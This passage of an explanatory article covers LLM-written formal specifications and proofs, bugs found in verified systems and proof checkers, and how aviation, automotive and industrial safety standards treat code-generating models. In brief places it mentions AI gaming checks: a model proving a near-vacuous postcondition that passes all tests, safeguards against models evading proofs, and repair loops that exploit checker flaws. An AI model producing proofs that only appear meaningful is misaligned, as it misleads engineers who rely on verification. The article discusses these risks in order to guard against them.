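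Another approach is to break the program on purpose and run the verifier again, as Dolog and colleagues did with their conveyor-belt model. AxDafny replaced programs with versions that return a constant or an empty result in the 234 of its 250 tasks where this was possible, and Dafny rejected all of these versions. This test would have exposed the Max contract. But passing it doesn't show that a contract captures every requirement. An early draft of one AxDafny specification asked for a set of chosen objects but allowed the same object twice. A language model comparing the specification with the problem statement found that mistake and 13 others that needed fixing.

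Any test with examples depends on which wrong answers the tester tries. Suppose the postcondition for Max required only that no number in the list exceed the result. For [5, 3, 7], it would reject every answer below 7 but accept 8. A tester who tried only answers that were too small would miss this error.

### Comparing a contract with a reference

A proof can compare two contracts on all inputs at once. If $(P_0, Q_0)$ is a trusted reference contract and $(P, Q)$ is the generated one, Wang, Jiang and colleagues ask Verus to prove four statements:

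$$P_0 \Rightarrow P \qquad Q \Rightarrow Q_0 \qquad P \Rightarrow P_0 \qquad Q_0 \Rightarrow Q$$

The first pair matters most for safety because it shows that the generated contract covers every input the reference covers and guarantees at least as much about the result. The other pair shows that the generated contract covers no other inputs and guarantees no more about the result than the reference does.

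One of their examples is a function that should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated contract required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to be in the collection. For the collection {[1, 2], [3]}, the contract would accept [9]. The program was verified, but Verus can't prove that the generated postcondition $Q$ implies the reference postcondition $Q_0$, because [9] satisfies only $Q$.

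The team applied these comparisons, along with tests with examples and the checks for empty contracts, to 13,716 files that five models generated for 762 tasks. Of the files that Verus accepted, only 42.3% passed all three without a warning. The tests rejected 23.6% of the accepted files. Of those that passed the tests, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

Not all of the remaining 57.7% were bad contracts. A failed proof may only mean that the prover did not find a proof that exists. In 84.1% of the accepted files that the comparison flagged, Verus failed to prove at least one statement in the second pair, which could mean that the generated contract is stricter than the reference. That is not dangerous in itself, since the program has to meet the stricter contract. Sometimes the reference was at fault. The team examined 61 suspicious reference contracts and judged 36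 to be probably defective. After one of them was repaired, 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had failed against it were equivalent to it.

The comparison also showed that the pipelines and models with the highest acceptance rates did not consistently write the most accurate contracts. Looser contracts are easier to satisfy, so a team that picked a tool by acceptance rate alone could choose the one whose contracts guarantee the least.

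New software usually has no reference contract, so *Clover* (2023) compares three descriptions of the same function: the code, the formal annotations and an English explanation. Dafny checks the code against the annotations. For the other comparisons, a language model reconstructs one description from another, and Clover checks whether the reconstruction matches the original. For example, if the English explanation is "returns the largest number in the list" but the annotation is only "result >= 0", a model would probably reconstruct the explanation as "returns a non-negative number", which doesn't match. This method needs no reference contract or tests, but a model that misreads an ambiguous requirement may make the same mistake in all three descriptions.

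### How well models write specifications

Early results were poor. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) introduced FormalBench, a benchmark of 700 correct Java programs for which models had to write specifications. Without examples in the prompt, the better models wrote a specification that the verifier could prove for about 10% of the programs. The best result with more elaborate prompts was 16.6%. The models also had to supply loop invariants for the verifier, so the score depends on both how well they state what a program does and how well they help prove it.

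Le-Cong and colleagues introduced faults into the programs to measure how much the specifications covered. The specifications GPT-4o wrote without examples detected about 80% of the faults.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tried to separate the two difficulties. Models wrote specifications for the HumanEval tasks in the Rocq proof assistant (formerly Coq). A language model then had to prove that each specification accepted the known correct results, and tried to prove that it accepted wrong ones. Success rates ranged from 1.22% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.05% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

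These scores probably make the models look worse than they were. Yang and colleagues point out that a proof may fail because the prover is weak, even if the specification is good. When Gemini ran the tests with correct results on specifications written by human experts, only 30.49% passed, and Gemini's own specifications did almost as well. Many of the models' failures were also harmless because Rocq rejected the specification for a syntax error.

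VeriContest gives a clearer picture because it runs most of the postconditions on examples. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct specification for 57.16% of the problems at the first attempt, and correct code for 97.51%. Claude Opus 4.7 managed 27.24% and 95.43%. The dangerous cases are specifications that are valid but wrong, since the verifier catches syntax errors. Going by the error figures that Xie and colleagues report, about one in six of GPT-5.5's valid specifications was wrong, and more than half of Claude's. (Some of these errors were in preconditions and may have been harmless.)

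In one case, Claude wrote a correct binary search for the problem of finding first and last positions, but the postcondition it proved required only that the result have two elements. The program passed every test, so neither the tests nor the verifier would have revealed that the proof established almost nothing.

### From writing proofs to writing specifications

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part of verification becomes choosing what to prove. Before a prover can start on a queue that several programs share, someone has to decide whether the important property is that items come out in order, that memory stays intact or that no program waits forever. They have a commercial interest in this argument, but there is independent evidence that proofs are becoming easier to produce.

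In May 2026, Xie and colleagues named proof generation as a central bottleneck, because GPT-5.5 proved only 13.82% of the VeriContest problems at the first attempt. In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all of them. They translated the programs and specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems, and the model could revise each proof using Lean's error messages. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. To guard against evasion, they required each theorem to match the one their software had generated, character for character, and Lean to report no axioms beyond its three standard ones.

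It is less certain whether specifications are still as hard for models. The results above come from models that were already being replaced by late 2026, and Serbanuta and colleagues gave their models expert-reviewed specifications. They say they don't yet know how well their results carry over to customers' software, for which someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

*Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that specifications also matter more as developers accept more generated code with little or no review, because a formal specification is then the only scalable way to check that the code does what they intended. This argument depends on the same developers reading the specification carefully. A specification is worth reviewing in place of the code only if it is shorter or clearer, and the VeCoGen contracts were longer than the programs.

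### One model for both the specification and the code

Having the same model write the specification and the code is convenient and doesn't make the verifier's check any less strict, but one misunderstanding can end up in both. For example, the gripper program that waited forever and its formal properties contained the same mistake about the sensor.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the VerusEval team) studied this risk with 1,403 C programs, 903 of them wrong. The researchers gave models an English requirement and a program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification. A good specification should make verification fail when the program is wrong. Some wrong programs passed, either because the specification was too weak to expose the fault or because the model had described what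 the program did instead of what it was required to do.

The team prompted the model to derive the expected preconditions and postconditions from the requirement alone, before it saw the code. Neither this nor the other advanced prompts solved the problem completely. In a method called HoarePrompt, a model reasons about the program in ordinary language. It predicted whether programs met their requirements better than verification with generated specifications did, so formal notation added no reliability when nobody had checked the specification.

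Asking the model to review its own work is only a partial remedy. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged 527 specifications it had written and accepted 49 of the 191 that tests had shown to be wrong, about a quarter. Separate agents aren't necessarily independent either. In VCG, for example, all the agents run on the same model. None of these studies compares one model in both roles with two different models, so it isn't clear how much a second model would help.

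For safety-critical code, it would be sensible to write the specification from the requirement before any code exists, have a person approve it, and then lock it, as Wesselink and colleagues did with their contracts. After that, it matters little which model writes the code and the proof. The person who approves the specification should also choose some wrong answers that it must reject. For the braking function, one would be not braking at 20 m/s with an obstacle 25 metres ahead. An engineer can write that example without knowing Dafny, and a contract that accepts it is wrong no matter how many proofs the verifier has accepted.

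## Proofs about real software, and bugs found in verified systems

Locking the braking function's specification settles what the proof has to show. But the car runs machine code rather than source code, on a particular processor, alongside an operating system and other programs that may have no proof. Until recently, hardly anyone had the resources to prove more than a small part of such a system.

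### seL4 and CompCert

The two best-known exceptions are an operating-system kernel and a compiler. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small kernel that controls which memory each program may use and when it runs. Its developers proved that its C code does what an abstract specification requires. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and about 435 lines of verified C per person-year. The original proof assumed that the C compiler, start-up code and hardware were correct.

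A compiler can undo a proof about source code. If it turned the $\geq$ in the braking function into $>$, the proof about the source would still be valid, but the car would again fail to brake at the exact threshold. The proof of the C compiler CompCert rules out mistakes of this kind in the parts it covers. As Paraskevopoulou (2026) explains in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, a compiler step is correct if the compiled program shows only behaviour that the source program could also show. Writing $[e]$ for the translation of $e$, the usual way to prove this for a deterministic language is to show that

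$$e \to e' \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; [e] \to^+ [e']$$

In words, whenever the source program takes a step, the compiled program takes one or more steps and arrives at the matching place.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert among the first major successes of large-scale software verification, because it is a realistic optimising compiler. CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

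Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to make such projects much cheaper, since a proof checker would reject any nonsense they wrote.

### From fuzz tests to specifications

Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The team started from the libraries' existing tests rather than writing the specifications from scratch.

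The tests are for fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs code on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz does this continuously for open-source software. Each library provides one or more entry points, short functions that hand the fuzzer's bytes to the library. For a made-up library that decodes radar messages, the entry point might be:

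```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    RadarMessage msg;
    if (decode(data, size, &msg)) {
        assert(msg.distance >= 0);
    }
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer can only report that it found no crash among the inputs it tried. The project asked Claude to prove the same thing for every input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property: for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. If $B$ is the compiled program, this is

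$$\forall x:\;\; |x| < 64\text{ MB} \;\Rightarrow\; B(x)\text{ exits normally}$$

The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them.

The work on each entry point went roughly like this:

1. The team compiled the entry point and the library into a single-threaded program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions.
2. They expressed the outcome expected by the fuzz test as a property of that machine code, within a model of the processor, of Linux and of a fixed memory budget.
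3. Claude wrote a proof for Rocq. Where a bug made the property false, Claude patched the library.
4. Rocq's kernel checked the proof against the property.

In a few weeks, this produced proofs for 239 entry points. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) both give their total length as about 180 million lines. OpenNET adds that a binary of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. People need to read only the property and the model, not the proofs.

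The newer project covered far more code than seL4 and took a few weeks rather than 20 person-years, but it proved a much weaker property. A no-crash proof shows only that a program never does certain things, while seL4's proof describes what the kernel does in response to every request.

The bugs are the best evidence that the proofs were useful. A false property can't be proved, so every attempt at a proof is also a search for bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

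Where Claude changed a library, the proof applies only to the changed version, so it doesn't benefit computers running the old one. The figure of 239 is also not a success rate. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic is also publishing specifications for entry points that Claude could not prove, along with the proofs that needed no code changes and the trusted parts of the model. Outsiders can rerun the checker on those proofs, so it matters less that the company reporting the results also sells Claude.

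### What a no-crash proof leaves out

A decoder that rejected every radar message, or reported every obstacle as 100 metres away, would satisfy the property above. The project aimed at security, where software crashes and memory errors matter most because attackers exploit them, but for a braking function a wrong distance can be as dangerous as a software crash.

The method could prove more with a stronger assertion. For example, an engineer could write an entry point that reads a speed and a distance, calls the braking function and asserts that it commands full braking whenever $v^2/(2a) \geq d$. Two 32-bit readings take only eight bytes, so a proof for all inputs under 64 MB would include every combination of them. The proof would still cover only a single call, not how far the car travels before the next one.

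The project included separate proofs that code computes the right answers. OpenNET describes two:

- Claude proved that the implementation of zlib compression in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the format.
- It also wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of the Python language and proved in Verus that the interpreter follows a formal description of what Python does.

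Python has no official formal description, so the second proof relied on the team's own description being accurate. The team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the differences in the other 850 or so were known edge cases. The proof shows that the interpreter matches the description, and the tests are evidence that the description matches real Python. A braking controller would also need both a proof and tests, but the tests would use measurements of a real car instead of CPython.

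OpenNET lists three risks that the proofs don't model: several threads running at once, libraries that a program loads only when it starts, and hardware faults. The first is the most troublesome for a controller. A single-threaded model leaves out interruptions, but the processor may interrupt the braking function to store a new radar reading. If this happens after the function has read the speed but before it reads the distance, the two values belong to different moments.

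### Other processors and stronger properties

Few of these libraries run on RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's remark that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". Leip's team works on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, which is much harder to model than RISC-V. In the small C library that Anthropic used, the function that compares two pieces of text compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions. In glibc, the usual C library on Linux, the version chosen for the team's x86 processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and it runs before the main program starts.

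After about six weeks, the team published what Leip believes is the first machine-checked proof to follow such a program from launch to exit. It shows that every run reaching the program's main function ends in a specified way. The theorem also allows a run to crash during start-up. The proof assumes a particular model of processor, a kernel that always provides the memory requested and no outside interference with the program.

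These exceptions would be serious for a brake controller, since a controller that crashes on start-up can't brake. But the theorem lists them, so an engineer can check whether each one holds in the car. A proof about source code usually makes similar assumptions about everything below the source code without listing them.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google (2026) proved stronger properties. They verified parts of libsignal, the reference code for the Signal messaging protocol, as machine code for 64-bit Arm processors. The proven properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then wrote the proofs without help. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these as the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees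 to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

The proofs total 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model being correct. These trusted lines are only 0.4% of the proofs, but that is still three times the number of lines of C in seL4. The processor model can be reused for other programs, but most of the specifications can't, so a new controller would need its own.

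### A compiler proof in about four days

Proofs about machine code don't rely on the compiler being correct, but they are enormous. The alternative is to prove the compiler correct once, as CompCert's developers did. Paraskevopoulou tried this with a language model on CertiCoq, which compiles programs from Rocq's own language to C or WebAssembly. People had already proved much of CertiCoq correct.

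The missing proof concerned a step that gives a name to every intermediate result. The stopping distance `(v * v) / (2 * b)`, for example, would become something like this:

```
let p = v * v in
let q = 2 * b in
let r = p / q in
r
```

The new names can clash with names used elsewhere in the program. If the compiler called the first result `d`, and the rest of the program used `d` for the distance to the obstacle, the car would compare its stopping distance with the wrong number. The theorem therefore has to cover whatever code comes next. If the original expression evaluates to some value, then running the translated code followed by any remaining program gives the same result as running that remaining program with the value filled in. This assumes that the remaining program doesn't use the names the translation created for itself. Stating the theorem for any remaining program lets the proof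 handle a long expression piece by piece, because the translation of the second piece is what remains after the first.

Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the whole proof. Paraskevopoulou gave high-level guidance, explained some of the reasoning in plain language (surprisingly rarely, according to the report) and reviewed the results, but wrote no Rocq proofs directly. The work took about 96 hours, measured from the change history, and produced about 7,800 lines. A related proof for another version of the step was 5,300 lines long and had taken experts several months.

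The experts' months and Claude's four days aren't directly comparable, because the experts had to invent the technique and Claude received their proof as a template. Adapting it still wasn't routine. One of the people behind the work had previously tried to do the adapted proof by hand and put it aside because of its complexity and a lack of time.

Claude also found that the part of the technique for programs that never finish doesn't carry over to the new step, and proved a counterexample. The final theorem covers only programs that finish, so it doesn't rule out the compiler turning a braking controller's endless main loop into a program that stops after an hour.

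### Bugs outside the proved part

Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field overall, but writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that hearing a system is "formally verified" doesn't fill him with confidence, because people mean very different things by the term. The program lean-zip is an example of this problem.

Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean version of the zlib compression software, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 search for bugs in lean-zip. A Claude agent received the code without the theorems and documentation, so that it wouldn't learn the program was verified and give up. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with almost 106 million executions, and found two bugs.

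The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on while it runs. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime asked for $24 + n$ bytes of memory. Computers with 64-bit numbers wrap round to zero at $2^{64}$, so for the largest possible $n$ the request became

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \;\equiv\; 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into that space. A 156-byte ZIP file with a stated content size of $2^{64}-1$ bytes triggered the bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

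The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads the headers of ZIP files, which no theorem covered. It used the size given in the header without checking it, so a tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program first compares the size in the header with the size of the file.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code. This is a good result, but it is stronger evidence for Lean's safety than for the theorems. The agent attributed it to Lean's type system, which would also protect a program that nobody had proved correct. And the tools checked for crashes and memory errors, not for the wrong output that the main theorem rules out.

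That theorem also applies only to files that lean-zip has compressed itself, not to the files an attacker would send. On its own, it would hold even for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, though the project proved other properties as well. Anthropic's no-crash proofs cover every file up to the size limit, including malicious ones, but they don't show that the output is correct. A controller that reads radar messages needs proof that it handles any input without crashing and that its results are correct.

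Older studies found bugs in the same places. Csmith, a 2011 tool, generates random C programs to find compilers that mistranslate them. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes but did find some in its front end, which was unverified at the time. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers have to act as one, and found 16 bugs. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on assumptions that did not hold.

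These studies support both the proofs and the worries about them. They also suggest that a team with a proved braking function, for example, should do as much fuzzing as it can on the code that decodes sensor messages and passes them to the function, because running millions of random inputs through the function itself is largely a waste.

### Proofs about a copy of the program

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite functions from CPython's C code in Lean, line by line, and prove theorems about the rewritten versions. This leaves a different gap, because the Lean copy might not match the C code. One function counts the numbers in a range, such as 0, 3, 6, 9. Lean's whole numbers have no upper limit, so the copy has to imitate C's arithmetic, which wraps round at $2^{64}$. If Claude had omitted this, a valid proof about the copy could have been wrong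 about Python.

To guard against such slips, the agents run each copy and the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before they prove anything, and a second agent reviews the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas.

The project has clearly worked as a way of finding bugs. It led to 418 bug reports, most of them minor, but about 55 describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Tolmach and Klaus mention a similar case at Anthropic, where formalizing a software kit with Opus 5.5 led to 16 sets of fixes after a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs are real, but add that a run like this doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. A bug found through an inaccurate copy of a program is easy to confirm in the original, but it is much harder to infer from a bug-free copy that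 the original has no bugs either.

A mechanical translator like Forge's is more dependable than an agent's copy. The developers of Lean (2026) describe how Microsoft verifies SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, this way. The tool Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, and the engineers go on optimising the Rust for particular processors while the proofs adapt. Translation can also go in the other direction. SampCert, which adds random noise to data to protect privacy, has proofs in Lean, and Amazon uses it in a commercial service. A special extractor turns the Lean into the code that runs, so the service depends on that extractor instead of on Lean's compiler, just as SymCrypt's verification depends on Aeneas.

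### Bugs in the checkers and compilers

In the summer of 2026, Lean's proof checker accepted an invalid proof. Kleppmann had thought this "virtually impossible", because a proof checker is small and itself verified.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. AI had helped produce it, and Lean accepted it. According to the Lean developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited a mistake in how Lean's kernel handled a certain kind of data type. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False". Anything follows from a contradiction, so anyone with that short proof could also have "proved" the braking controller with the wrong guard correct. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

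A second flaw was outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a very short proof of the theorem as correct. The flaw was in a low-level function for cutting up text and affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The security company came across it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. A small kernel therefore isn't quite enough, because users see its result through other software.

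Neither case shows that ordinary proofs are likely to be wrong, because someone who writes an honest proof is unlikely to hit such a flaw by accident. The risk is somewhat higher with a repair loop, which stops at the first answer the checker accepts, however the model arrived at it. A model that makes thousands of attempts at a false theorem has many more chances to hit a flaw than a person does. With little extra work, a team can recheck its proofs after every fix to the checker, without rewriting them, and can run them through a second, independently written checker, which would accept the same invalid proof only if it had the same flaw.

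A verifier that has to construct a proof is harder to get right than a checker that is given one. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel. These descend from the packet filters for which Necula and Lee proposed proof-carrying code, but they carry no proof, so a verifier in the kernel analyses each program and decides whether it is safe. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* that Claude found more than 100 flaws in that verifier.

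The same work found a bug that had been in the Rust compiler for more than seven years. Rust's "safe" subset is meant to ensure that code never accesses invalid memory. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to prove this, it found dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it. Verus relies on the compiler to enforce Rust's rules, so a bug like this could undermine a Verus proof. A proof about the machine code would fail for such a program, because the faulty read appears in the instructions.

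Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs last so long because a compiler that accepts a program it should reject doesn't crash, so automated tools don't detect the error. The researchers compared four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the two simplest worked best. According to Faisal, these were asking the model to review the code and asking it to attempt an informal proof, where each failed step points to a possible bug.

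### The trusted base of a braking controller

For the braking function, the trusted base runs from the written requirement down to the brakes. The table follows it in that order.

| Link | What could go wrong | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | It forbids hitting the car ahead but ignores the car behind | Engineers' review, and simulation with independently designed traffic |
| Formal specification | It has $>$ instead of $\geq$ | A person reads it and tries wrong answers that it must reject |
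| Model of the car and road | The road is wet and the brakes are weaker than assumed | Track measurements, and monitoring while driving |
| Controller logic | The guard leaves out the speed gained before the next decision | Proof |
| Translation into a model, if there is one | The model leaves out a branch of the code | Proof about the code itself, or random tests that compare the two |
| Proof checker | It accepts a proof of a false statement | A second checker, and rechecking after fixes |
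| Compiler | The machine code differs from the source | A verified compiler, or proof about the machine code |
| Runtime, operating system and drivers | A malformed radar message crashes the program | No-crash proofs, fuzzing, or a verified kernel such as seL4 |
| Timing | Another task delays the controller | Timing analysis, and measurement on the final hardware |
| Processor and memory | The chip differs from its model, or a stored bit flips | Comparison of chip and model, error-correcting memory, duplicate processors |
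| Sensors and brakes | The radar reads too far, or the brake pads are worn | Calibration, inspection and self-tests |

Proof can now cover the controller logic, the compiler and a growing share of the software around them, but it can't establish whether a requirement is sensible or how well a tyre grips. The links between the software and the physical world need both proof and other evidence. A fault in those links, such as a timing error, can make a system fail even though its proof is correct.

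The guard for safe acceleration relied on a decision being made at least every half second. At a speed of 20 m/s, with braking at 5 m/s² and acceleration at 2 m/s², it allowed the car to accelerate if the obstacle was at least 54.35 metres away. Suppose the car is at exactly that distance, and another program keeps the processor busy, so the next decision comes after 0.7 seconds. By then the car has covered 14.49 metres and is travelling at 21.4 m/s. It needs 45.8 metres to stop but has only 39.86 metres, so it hits the obstacle at about 28 km/h. The guard, the proof and the machine code are all correct. A proof that the software never crashes would not help either, because it sets no deadline. To find the fault, engineers have to work out the longest delay that the other programs can cause, then measure the finished control unit under its heaviest load.

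Hardware faults can also corrupt data suddenly. For example, a radiation particle can flip a single bit in a memory chip. A stored distance of 50 metres, which is 110010 in binary, becomes 114 metres if the next higher bit changes from 0 to 1. A proof about the program can't prevent this, because it assumes that memory returns what the program stored. Error-correcting memory repairs most such flips. Running the same code on two processors and comparing their outputs can reveal an error in one processor, but not a mistake in the program, since that would affect both.

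The model of the processor is easier to test than the model of the road. A team can run the same random instructions on the chip and on the model and compare every result, millions of times an hour, much as Andrews and Zhang compare their copies with real Python. Nobody can sample roads and weather that way, but the controller can compare the deceleration it commands with the deceleration it measures. If it commands 5 m/s² and measures 4, an assumption of the proof has failed, and the controller can switch to the longer distances proved for weaker brakes. But it can detect the failure only after it has started to brake, which may be too late to avoid the obstacle ahead.

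## What safety standards and practising engineers require

Before the braking function can go into a car, its makers have to convince an assessor that every part of the trusted base is sound. Safety standards set out the evidence they need. The main ones are DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61508 for industrial plant. All three are older than the language models that now write code, but such a model is a software tool, and the standards have detailed rules for software tools such as compilers and code generators.

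### AI that writes code and AI that runs in the product

Running a neural network in a car is different from using a language model to write the car's software, though people often confuse the two. A neural network that recognises pedestrians runs whenever someone drives the car. If a language model writes a braking function in C, the car runs only the C function. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, points out that systems that learn from data depend heavily on that data, and that requirements may not fully describe their behaviour. An ordinary C function has neither problem, even if a language model wrote it.

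Some objections to language models apply to only one of these uses. Aerospace America's *Framing AI in Aerospace at AIAA Aviation Forum 2026* (2026) quotes Gregory Roth, who argues that software is deterministic, while language models rely on stochastic approximations, which "won't fly" in safety-critical environments. This is a good reason not to let a language model make braking decisions in a moving car, but a much weaker objection to C code that a model wrote in advance, because a random process can produce a deterministic program.

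Under all three standards, the requirements for a model that writes code depend on whether its errors could reach the product and whether anything would catch them first.

### Aviation

DO-178C assigns each program a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. A supplement, DO-333, covers formal methods, and a companion document, DO-330, covers tools. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains how the rules for tools work. The required tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the level of the program and on what the tool could do wrong:

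| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its results also justify cutting other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14, according to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the bodies that publish these documents. For TQL-5, the applicant can treat the tool as a black box and needs no records of its development.

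The code a language model generates becomes part of the software, so at level A the model would need to be qualified to tool qualification level 1 (TQL-1). Its developers would have to write requirements for everything the model does, then verify its design and code against them. The makers of a conventional code generator like KCG can do this, but nobody knows how to do it for a model with billions of weights that learned its behaviour from examples instead of implementing a design.

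A tool needs no qualification if the company verifies the tool's output without relying on the tool. The Forum for Aeronautical Software gives the example of compilers, which aerospace projects typically don't qualify because they test the compiled program.

Many tool errors are also harmless. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) counts a crash, code that won't compile and badly written comments among them. An error affects safety only if the tool's output differs from what the input specifies and no later step detects the difference. In Nouri and colleagues' experiment, when CodeLlama failed to produce code that compiled, it wasted time but created no danger.

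### Cars and industrial plant

ISO 26262 bases a tool's confidence level (TCL) on tool impact and tool error detection. Tool impact is TI2 if a malfunction could put an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one, and TI1 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if the company has high confidence that it would prevent or detect the malfunction, TD2 if it has medium confidence and TD3 if it has less.

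| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For other tools, the qualification methods depend on the product's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. At ASIL D, the highest, the standard highly recommends either validating the tool or using one whose makers followed a safety standard. It gives less weight to experience from earlier projects.

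IEC 61508 sorts tools into three classes. As Ibrahim and Durak note, a T1 tool contributes nothing to the executable code. Text editors are usually T1. A T2 tool, such as a test program or a prover, can miss a fault but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, contributes to the executable code, so a language model that writes code is T3. A company that uses a T3 tool needs evidence that the tool works as specified, or effective measures to control the failures that its faults could cause.

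The European railway software standard EN 50128 also sorts tools into classes. AdaCore (2021) describes T3 as the most demanding class and says it qualified a C compiler in that class for Alstom.

### A braking function at ASIL D

Suppose that a language model writes the braking function and that a failure could kill, so the function is at ASIL D. The demands on the model and on the verifier change with the amount of checking:

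1. **No check.** The model might write $>$ instead of $\geq$, so its impact is TI2. Nothing would detect the mistake, so error detection is TD3 and the result is TCL3. The company would have to validate the model as a tool. In the VeriContest benchmark, GPT-5.5 wrote wrong code for about one problem in 40, and no assessor would accept that rate from an unchecked code generator at ASIL D.
2. **Seven simulated scenarios.** The wrong guard for safe acceleration would pass seven random runs about 9% of the time, and smaller faults would pass more often. This supports medium confidence at best, so the model is at TCL2 or TCL3 and still needs qualification.
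3. **A full check.** A person approves the specification, a verifier proves the code against it, and engineers review the code and test it on the control unit. If the company can argue that these steps would almost certainly catch a mistake, error detection is TD1. The model drops to TCL1 and needs no qualification.
4. **The verifier.** If the verifier accepts a false proof, a fault could reach the car, so its impact is TI2. If nothing else would reveal the false proof, the verifier is at TCL3, and the company has to qualify it instead of the model.

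The last step is much easier than qualifying a language model because a verifier has a fixed version and a definite job. A team can validate it by checking that it rejects every program in a set with known faults. In 2020, AdaCore announced that three of its development and verification tools for Ada, SPARK and C had been qualified under ISO 26262 and IEC 61508. A second, independently written checker could also reduce the demands on the first.

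The company can't exempt the model from qualification on the grounds that the verifier will catch its mistakes, and then exempt the verifier on the grounds that the model's tests will catch the verifier's mistakes, because that reasoning is circular. Tests written by the same model need an independent check before they count as a way of detecting errors.

The other two standards lead to roughly the same place:

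| | Model, output unchecked | Model, output fully checked | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, level A | TQL-1 | No qualification | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if its proofs replace other work |
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | TCL3 | TCL1, no qualification | Up to TCL3 |
| IEC 61508 | T3 | T3, with measures against its faults | T2 |

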